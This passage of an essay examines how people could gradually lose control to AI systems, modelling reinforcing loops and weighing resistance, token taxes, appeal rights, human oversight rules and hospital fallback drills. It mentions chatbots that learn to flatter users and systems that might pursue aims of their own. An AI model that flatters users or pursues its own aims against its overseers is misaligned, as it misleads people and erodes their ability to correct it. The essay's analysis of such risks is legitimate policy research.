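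The last part of the loop has less support. *Automation, Trade Unions and Involuntary Atypical Employment* (2024) found that robots pushed more people in 13 EU countries into part-time and temporary jobs they didn't want, but the effect was smaller where union agreements covered more workers. Unions can also influence who loses work first. Equitable Growth's *Research shows unions dampen support for right-wing populism* describes a German telecommunications agreement that requires automation to reduce subcontracting before it affects employees. Weaker unions would presumably win fewer agreements like this. But none of these studies shows the whole loop. For example, none shows that the votes unions lost in Congress led companies to install more robots.

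Companies can also reinforce the loop directly by paying for election campaigns. Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that political groups backed by OpenAI and the investment firm a16z spent heavily on the 2026 US midterm elections to block state rules on AI and punish the lawmakers who proposed them.

### How strong the feedback would have to be

Suppose we could score people's control out of 100, and they lose 10 points. If every loss causes a further loss k times as large, the total is

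10 + 10k + 10k² + … = 10 / (1 − k),

provided k is less than 1. The total is 20 points if k is 0.5, and 100 points, or everything, if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and people go on losing control until they have none left.

Losses of control can therefore reinforce one another without removing all control. When k is 0.5, for example, people still keep 80 of their 100 points. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, describe a loop in which inequality weakens democracy and a weaker democracy does less to reduce it. They think the loop could end in a new equilibrium, with much larger income gaps and a weaker voice for ordinary citizens. That would be a serious loss, but it could still leave people with some control.

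To find k for a single loop, we multiply the strengths of its links. If each of four links passes on 80% of the loss, k is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, and the first 10 points grow to only 17. A loss therefore tends to fade along a long chain of causes unless at least one link amplifies it. But the strengths of separate loops are added together, so if three loops this strong fed back into the same loss, k would be about 1.23.

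Nobody has measured k. The robot studies estimate single links, in units such as union members and votes in Congress, so we can't simply multiply their estimates together. Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points in these systems as an open research question.

Sahoo's simulations, in which human capacity falls beyond recovery within decades, don't fill this gap. They assume that institutions lose 8% of their capacity a year if they delegate everything to AI, and another 9% if they leave that capacity unused. Sahoo took these rates from research on outsourcing, memory and lost skills, not from governments that use AI. In the model's main equation, capacity can fall or stay level but never rise, so the simulations assume much of the irreversibility they seem to demonstrate.

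### The missing resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual loss of control contain only feedback that makes things worse. They show people as onlookers, although workers and voters have often fought back against disruptive technology. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s.

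In the formula, resistance reduces k. If each lost point causes a further loss of 0.9 points but also provokes people into winning back 0.5, the net value of k is 0.4. An initial loss of 10 points then grows to about 17 instead of 100. If people win back more than the further loss, k is negative and the total loss is less than 10 points.

Jedlička also argues that people respond to what they think is happening, even when they are wrong. A rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. Voters may demand limits on AI if a company blames it for layoffs caused by the company's own bad decisions. Predictions of disempowerment could even turn out false because they frighten people into preventing it. Jedlička calls an upheaval of this kind a "social singularity", because it could come before any technological one.

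Countries will also respond differently. Jedlička expects the European Union, with its stronger protections for workers, to absorb job losses better than the United States. Such differences make it less likely that people everywhere would lose control in the same way.

The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss protest and revolution but expect AI surveillance to suppress them. Jedlička is right that they say little about what people might do before governments have such powerful surveillance. But people can resist and still lose. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the power looms stayed in use. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order.

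### Pushback so far

The 2026 midterms directly tested whether AI companies could turn money into political influence, and their most expensive efforts failed. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that groups funded by the AI and cryptocurrency industries had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing sides of those races and $28.3 million on the winning sides. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) adds that most of the Republicans whom the AI groups backed lost. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the AI groups had changed tactics before the vote because of a backlash in both parties.

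These results don't prove that the money was wasted. Most of the races the two industries spent on were for safe seats, and the winners may still feel grateful. The president's party also usually does badly in midterms, so many of the Republicans might have lost anyway. But Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about data centres helped Democrats in important races. Local opposition had already helped to block or delay $64 billion of American data centre projects by March 2025, according to the research group Data Center Watch.

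Strikes have also worked for two groups whose work employers couldn't yet replace. Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a rule that studios can't require them to use AI. American dockworkers struck for three days in October 2024 and later secured limits on automation in ports.

Parliaments have shown much less resistance. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) searched 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Even in 2026, fewer than 1% of speeches dealt with AI and work. The table shows what politicians proposed when they discussed it.

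| Proposed response | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Helping companies and governments adopt AI | 55.2% |
| Regulating or restricting it | 21.8% |
| Training workers | 20.6% |
| Compensating those who lose out | 2.3% |

Only radical left parties mainly wanted to regulate or restrict AI, while greens were evenly split. Radical right parties joined business-friendly ones in promoting it, even though earlier research found that workers threatened by automation are more likely to vote for the radical right. Those workers may be supporting parties that would speed up their replacement. Governing parties were keener on AI than opposition parties, even after Chueri and Törnberg controlled for ideology, so some of the resistance might fade when the parties behind it take office.

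Politicians' speeches may not predict the laws they pass, and their positions may move closer to their voters' over time. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new data centres. But *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that many people fear for their jobs while a majority seem optimistic about AI's overall effect, and that survey answers depend on how the question is framed.

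This evidence counts against scenarios in which people hardly react. It is much weaker evidence that their reactions will keep k low, because companies have continued to adopt AI throughout.

### Whether resistance would last

Competition can put anyone who holds back at a disadvantage. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models companies that replace workers even though they can all see that they will lose customers as a result. Suppose each of ten companies can save €10,000 a year by replacing one worker. Each replaced worker then spends less, which reduces the ten companies' combined profit by €20,000, or €2,000 each. A company that replaces its worker therefore gains €8,000, whatever the others do. But if all ten do so, each saves €10,000 and loses €20,000.

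A voluntary agreement to keep the workers wouldn't hold, because each company would profit by breaking it. The example assumes that nothing replaces the workers' lost spending, but in practice the owners would spend some of what they saved. Still, companies have the same reason to abandon any restraint that costs them more than they gain from it. A law could bind all ten companies, but governments compete as well. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be those where citizens have the least influence.

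Competition doesn't defeat every restriction, though. Rich countries banned child labour and shortened the working week while trading with countries that did neither. It helped that educated, rested workers were more productive, which would matter less if AI did most of the work.

People may also lose the means to resist. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that strikes, boycotts and votes have restrained the powerful only because human labour was scarce enough to matter. Its author is least certain about this step, which is more convincing for strikes than for votes. The writers and dockworkers won because their employers needed them. The voters who rejected candidates backed by AI companies weren't threatening to stop work, and residents can oppose a data centre whether or not they have jobs. This kind of resistance could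 last as long as elections and planning rules do.

If resistance does depend partly on people being needed, k will rise as AI improves. In the earlier example, people won back 0.5 points for each point lost. If they could win back only 0.1, the net value of k would rise from 0.4 to 0.8, and an initial loss of 10 points would grow to 50 instead of 17. Successful resistance today is therefore only limited evidence of what people could do once AI can replace most of them.

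### What would make a loss permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki count people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and will never again have a realistic way to regain it. Showing that people have little influence at some moment doesn't establish that they are permanently disempowered.

Most Black citizens of the American South lost the vote around 1900 and regained it only after the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Many lived their whole adult lives without it, which shows that a loss of control can be terrible even if it isn't permanent. They regained the vote partly because the federal government could overrule the southern states, and partly because bus companies and other businesses needed Black customers, which gave boycotts some force. Other losses have ended when a ruler died. Spain held free elections less than two years after the dictator Francisco Franco died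 in 1975.

A loss of control would be permanent only if all such routes closed, and AI could help close several. Police and soldiers grow old and sometimes change sides, but a government could keep copying an AI system trained to enforce its policies. Help from outside would also be less likely if every country depended on similar systems. Chin and colleagues note that humanity has been resilient because its many parts tended not to fail for the same reasons.

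Lost skills could make it harder to regain control even if nobody tried to prevent it. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a model of dependence on AI in which, over a range of conditions, whether people end up capable or dependent is determined by which they were at the start. In the model, restoring the old conditions therefore wouldn't restore the old skills. The model's link to real data is weak because it relies partly on a fall in school mathematics scores that could have many causes. People can also relearn skills from books and recordings, so lost skills would probably prolong a loss of control but not make it permanent, unless someone stopped people from relearning them.

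### Whether a slow process leaves time to respond

People might respond too late to a gradual loss of control if they wait for obvious harm. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that "gradual" might mean only a few years. It also says that people could lose the ability to recover control long before they suffer the worst consequences. A gradual loss still seems less dangerous than a sudden one because people can notice it and change course, as governments did when scientists found that the ozone layer was thinning.

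How much time people have depends on how long each round of losses takes. If k is 1.1, an initial loss of 10 points leads to the loss of all 100 by the seventh further round. That would take 28 years if each round takes four years because companies have to wait for an election to get the rules changed, or seven years if each round takes one. The European Union's law on platform work took five years to get from a proposal to the deadline for national laws.

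It would also be hard to tell from the early rounds whether the losses would level off. After two further rounds, people would have lost about 27 points if k were 0.9 and 33 if it were 1.1. Current measures of control are far too rough to detect that difference, so people would have to decide how strongly to respond without knowing which case they were in.

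## What could keep outcomes under human control

People can fix a weakness without knowing how far a loss of control would go, but such fixes may not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and they expect legal limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. Such limits reduce AI's benefits, and the more they do so, the more companies gain by evading them. Remedies that sacrifice few of those benefits, or that also help whoever has to carry them out, therefore seem more likely to last.

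### Income that doesn't come from work

If wages shrink, people will need another source of income and governments will need another source of tax revenue. Irwin and colleagues propose taxing tokens, the words and pieces of words that AI companies bill customers for. The companies would pay a percentage of what they billed. Each country would tax the tokens its residents used, so countries without AI companies would also get revenue, and companies couldn't avoid the tax by moving their data centres abroad. Companies with revenue below some threshold would be exempt.

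Under a token tax, AI companies might under-report their tokens, so Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to check. A cloud company would first try to verify the count from outside the model. If that failed, it would charge a standard rate based on average use, much as Norway has done with oil companies. As a last resort, auditors would look inside the model, which AI companies would resist because it could expose their trade secrets. Irwin and colleagues admit that nobody can yet use the first two methods reliably, so for now the tax would need the most intrusive one. A business that ran a downloaded model on its own computers would avoid all three methods.

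Irwin and colleagues would apply the tax only to final use, such as a person paying for a chatbot, because they don't want to discourage investment. A firm that replaced its accountants with AI would therefore owe nothing. The tax could raise money, but it would do little to slow the replacement of workers, and much of the value AI creates would go untaxed.

Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing computation, because a computation tax would fall by half if a model needed half the computation to write the same text. But if competition then halved the price of the text, a tax set as a percentage of that price would halve as well. A fixed charge per token would avoid this problem, though it would be hard to set fairly, because the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others. Small countries might also struggle to introduce any such tax alone. When European countries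 taxed digital services, the United States threatened them with tariffs.

A government could pay out the revenue as a dividend, or give people shares in the companies that profit from AI. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil money. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to the money. Shares in people's own names are harder to take back, but people can sell them. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, many poor people sold theirs at once for very little, and a few investors built up large stakes. A ban on selling would have prevented this, but it would also have stopped people from selling in an emergency.

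Kulveit and colleagues object that state support would only shift people's worry from whether the economy will serve them to whether the state will. Citizens would depend on payments from a government that no longer needed their work.

Spreading the sources of income would help a little. Suppose a family lives on €30,000 a year. If all of it comes from the government, officials who dislike the family's politics can threaten to withhold all of it. If a third comes from the government, a third from shares and a third from a local trust, they can withhold only €10,000. The government could still tax or seize the rest, but it would probably have to change the law, and other shareholders would object.

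Many pensioners already live on state payments and still have political influence, so the objection isn't decisive. But it is a reason to set up the payments while governments still need workers and voters can insist on good terms. Irwin and colleagues agree that governments should pass the tax before they lose their reasons to look after citizens, but suggest phasing it in only once AI profits are enormous, to protect innovation. Governments could do both by passing a law now that takes effect when profits reach a set level, although a later government could repeal it.

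Kulveit and colleagues also mention taxing AI to subsidise human work in important sectors. This would preserve skills, but it would restore people's leverage only if the work were needed.

### Reasons, appeals and reversal

A person harmed by an automated decision can do little about it without knowing the reason. They also need to reach someone with the authority to change it while a change would still help. A claimant who is evicted after losing benefits and then wins an appeal gets the money back but not the home. Suspending the decision until someone hears the appeal would prevent this, though some payments would go to people who weren't entitled to them.

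In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally bans important decisions made solely by machine. AK Europa (2026) notes exceptions, for example when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person explicitly consents. In those two cases, people can ask for a human to step in and contest the result themselves. The European Commission has proposed loosening the ban, but EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that member states left the change out of a draft compromise.

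The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when "high-risk" AI contributes to a decision that significantly harms someone. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the organisation must explain what part the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. AlgoSoc points out that this right matters only where the GDPR doesn't already provide one. The right also doesn't entitle anyone to have the decision changed, so a courier who lost work because of a mistake could get a clear explanation of it and still have no work.

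The AI Act's main rule on delegation requires human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them safely. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*.

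These oversight duties don't apply yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the EU postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The table gives the new dates from the amended law on EUR-Lex.

| High-risk AI system | Oversight duties apply from |
|---|---|
| New systems for uses such as hiring, education, policing and essential services | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
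| New systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

A company that starts using a hiring system in November 2027 and never redesigns it could therefore avoid the duties indefinitely. The right to an explanation began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and the postponement doesn't mention it. But this right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those don't apply until December 2027, so people may find the right hard to use before then.

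Colorado went further with a 2026 law, which replaced a broader one from 2024. It gives people harmed by an important automated decision the right to correct false data and ask for "meaningful human review". ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* says companies must provide this review only as far as is "commercially reasonable". That limit could weaken the right to review where people need it most, since a company that makes millions of small decisions can argue that reviewing them would cost too much.

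The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as similar rules in California (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). But the AI company xAI has challenged it in court, and LawFuel reported in June that Colorado can't enforce it until 14 days after a judge rules on xAI's request to block it. The US Chamber of Commerce asks Colorado to give businesses more time, at least a year after it publishes its final rules, and complains that the state hasn't estimated what the rules will cost (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

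Even a strong right of appeal corrects only the decisions that people challenge. If an agency's software wrongly rejects 10,000 claims, 10% of those people appeal, and 60% of them win, 9,400 mistakes remain. Requiring the agency to search for similar cases after each successful appeal could correct many more of them.

### Which decisions to keep for people

A government could go beyond appeals and require a person to make certain decisions. The AI Act has a version of this rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Countries can exempt the police and border authorities, whose mistakes may do the most harm.

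Keeping people in every decision would mean losing lives and wealth. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with over 100,000 women, AI sorted breast scans by risk so that one radiologist could read most of them instead of the usual two. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and screening found 29% more cancers. Requiring two people to read every scan would have taken more of the time of scarce doctors and left some of those cancers undetected. A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial doesn't support removing people altogether.

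People can also do harm by overruling a machine. In 2002, the crew of a Russian airliner over southern Germany received an instruction to climb from their collision-avoidance software and an instruction to descend from an air traffic controller. The crew followed the controller and hit a cargo plane that was descending on its own software's instructions. All 71 people on the two planes died. But in 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after faulty software repeatedly pushed their noses down and the pilots couldn't overcome it.

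The cost argument is convincing for fast or numerous decisions with a clear right answer, because people often review these badly. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* said, "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea." The argument is less convincing for decisions about what to aim for, because accuracy can't settle questions such as whether a town should keep its hospital or spend the money on schools.

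There is also a good case for reserving for humans those decisions where someone's refusal could protect people, such as whether to use force against a crowd, imprison someone or postpone an election. Soldiers and officials have sometimes stopped a coup by disobeying orders, so keeping humans in these roles can be valuable even if a machine might make fewer mistakes. This protection requires enough people who can refuse without being ruined. If one official can approve 10,000 arrests with a click, a ruler has to persuade only that official, even though the law may count the arrests as human decisions.

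### Training chatbots to leave people's judgment intact

Chatbots learn to flatter people partly because users rate answers before they know the consequences. Developers could collect ratings later instead. In 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues tried a version of this by showing people or AI raters simulated consequences of a chatbot's advice before they judged it. The resulting models misled users less and helped them reach their goals more often. Real consequences are harder to collect, because the results of leaving a job or a marriage may take years to appear, and the person never learns how staying would have turned out.

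Developers can also test whether a model supports people's ability to decide for themselves. HumanAgencyBench, which Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues published in 2025, checks, for instance, whether a model corrects false beliefs, leaves important decisions to the user and avoids manipulating their values. The models they tested gave only low to moderate support, and those that did well on one measure could do badly on another. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, a difference that a single score for autonomy could hide.

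Testing single answers can't detect a slow change over months. A company could randomly assign willing users to one of two versions of its chatbot, one more flattering than the other, then ask them six months later which decisions they regretted and whether they still consulted friends. Kulveit and colleagues recommend monitoring the influence of chatbots already in use. That would mean analysing private conversations, and the company has a reason not to investigate thoroughly if users prefer the flattering version. Independent researchers would be more credible, but they would need the company's data.

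Developers could also go too far in making chatbots leave decisions to users. Someone who asks which of two train tickets to buy doesn't want a discussion of their values. If a chatbot withheld a clear answer about a dangerous symptom so that the user could decide for themselves, the user would have less control over their health.

### Being able to switch or do without

An AI supplier's leverage depends on what its customers would lose by leaving. Suppose a hospital loses €40,000 for each day without its scheduling system and needs 90 days to install another. Leaving would cost it €3.6 million, so it might accept almost any smaller price rise. If staff could run a basic schedule themselves, the loss might be €10,000 a day. If the hospital had also kept its data in a format that other systems could read, switching might take 20 days, and leaving would cost €200,000. The same preparation would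 help if the system pursued aims of its own, or if a government suddenly ordered its maker to withdraw it.

Some laws already encourage this kind of preparation. The EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to help customers move to a competitor, and EU rules on banks' technology require tested plans for leaving important suppliers. But the right to leave offers little protection if every alternative runs on the same model or in the same data centre, because one fault could disable them all. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the hospital would have several suppliers without the variety it needs.

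People's ability to work without AI can weaken without anyone noticing. At four Polish centres, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI to spot growths. Afterwards, the share fell to 22.4% in colonoscopies they did without AI. The 2025 study, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, compared different patients at different times, so AI may not have caused the whole drop. Still, hospitals that count on their doctors to manage without AI have good reason to check that they can.

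### A hospital that tests itself every month

A hospital could check its scheduling system with two exercises a month. The AI Act probably doesn't treat ordinary scheduling as high-risk, though it does cover systems that prioritise emergency patients. The Act also doesn't specify how to verify that people can override a system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses this problem.

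To find out whether staff can overrule the system, a manager secretly plants 20 errors in draft schedules each month, such as an operation booked for a day when the surgeon is away. Before any patient is affected, the manager removes the errors that staff missed. If staff correct 14 of the 20 in the first month, the true share they would correct could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%, because the sample is small. After six months with the same results, the range narrows to between 61% and 77%. The manager also records whether each correction lasts, because a system that recalculates the schedule every hour might put the error back.

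Suppose a hospital tests whether its staff can replace its AI scheduling system by having them build the next day's schedule from a saved copy of its records. The hospital uses their schedule only if it is safe, so the test can't delay anyone's treatment. The staff have eight hours, because the real schedule has to be ready by morning. In January they finish in six. By June they need eleven, because two experienced schedulers have retired and nobody has learned their work. The hospital still has the legal right to cancel its contract, but in practice it can no longer do without the system. It can train two people now, which would be much harder during a breakdown.

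If four people each spend eight hours a month practising without the AI system, that takes 384 hours a year, about a fifth of a full-time job. This seems manageable for a hospital but may be too much for a village clinic, which could share trained staff with nearby clinics. But sharing staff won't help if every clinic in the region loses the same system on the same day, so the region would occasionally need to rehearse for that too.

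The exercises can't show whether the system is pursuing the right goal. Staff might correct every planted error and rebuild the schedule in an hour while the system followed instructions to put profitable operations ahead of urgent ones. The hospital would have to compare waiting times with medical need to notice this, and patients or the town council would need some way to change the instructions.

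### Measuring how much control people have

Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track human influence, but they acknowledge there is often no outside standard for measuring it. The table gives five possible indicators, some of which are theirs.

| Indicator | Possible warning sign | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | It falls | Whether employers still need the workers they pay less, and who owns the capital |
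| Decisions made without a person | They become more common | People who approve everything unread, and how much each decision matters |
| Spending directed by AI | It grows | Whether AI is buying what someone asked for, and purchases that people approve without understanding |
| Success rate of appeals | It changes sharply | People who never appeal |
| Time needed to run a service without AI | It rises | Whether the service pursues the right goals, and failures that affect everyone at once |

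Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from those of labour and capital. This would be more informative than labour's share alone, which could also fall because of rising rents. But an AI system's earnings legally belong to its owner, so statisticians would have to estimate how much of a company's profit came from AI rather than from its brand or buildings.

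The success rate of appeals is especially easy to misread, because a low rate could mean that the decisions are good or that the appeals process is useless. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of America's public health insurance for older people, patients and doctors appealed about 12% of refusals to approve treatment in 2023, according to the health research group KFF. They won, at least in part, about 82% of the time. Those who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who didn't, but the high success rate suggests that many other patients accepted refusals they could have overturned.

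An agency could estimate how many mistakes its appeals process misses by having independent experts check a random sample of its decisions. Suppose it makes 100,000 decisions and the experts find 15 mistakes in a sample of 500. That suggests about 3,000 mistakes overall. Appeals that corrected 300 of them would have caught only about a tenth, even if nearly everyone who appealed won.

When managers' pay or reputations depend on an indicator, they have a reason to improve the number even in ways that don't give people more control. An agency can reduce its count of "decisions made without a person" by hiring someone to approve decisions without reviewing them, and a hospital can hold its fallback test on a quiet Sunday with its best staff. Outside inspectors could choose the day and the ward, but they would need enough expertise to tell a workable schedule from one that only looks finished.
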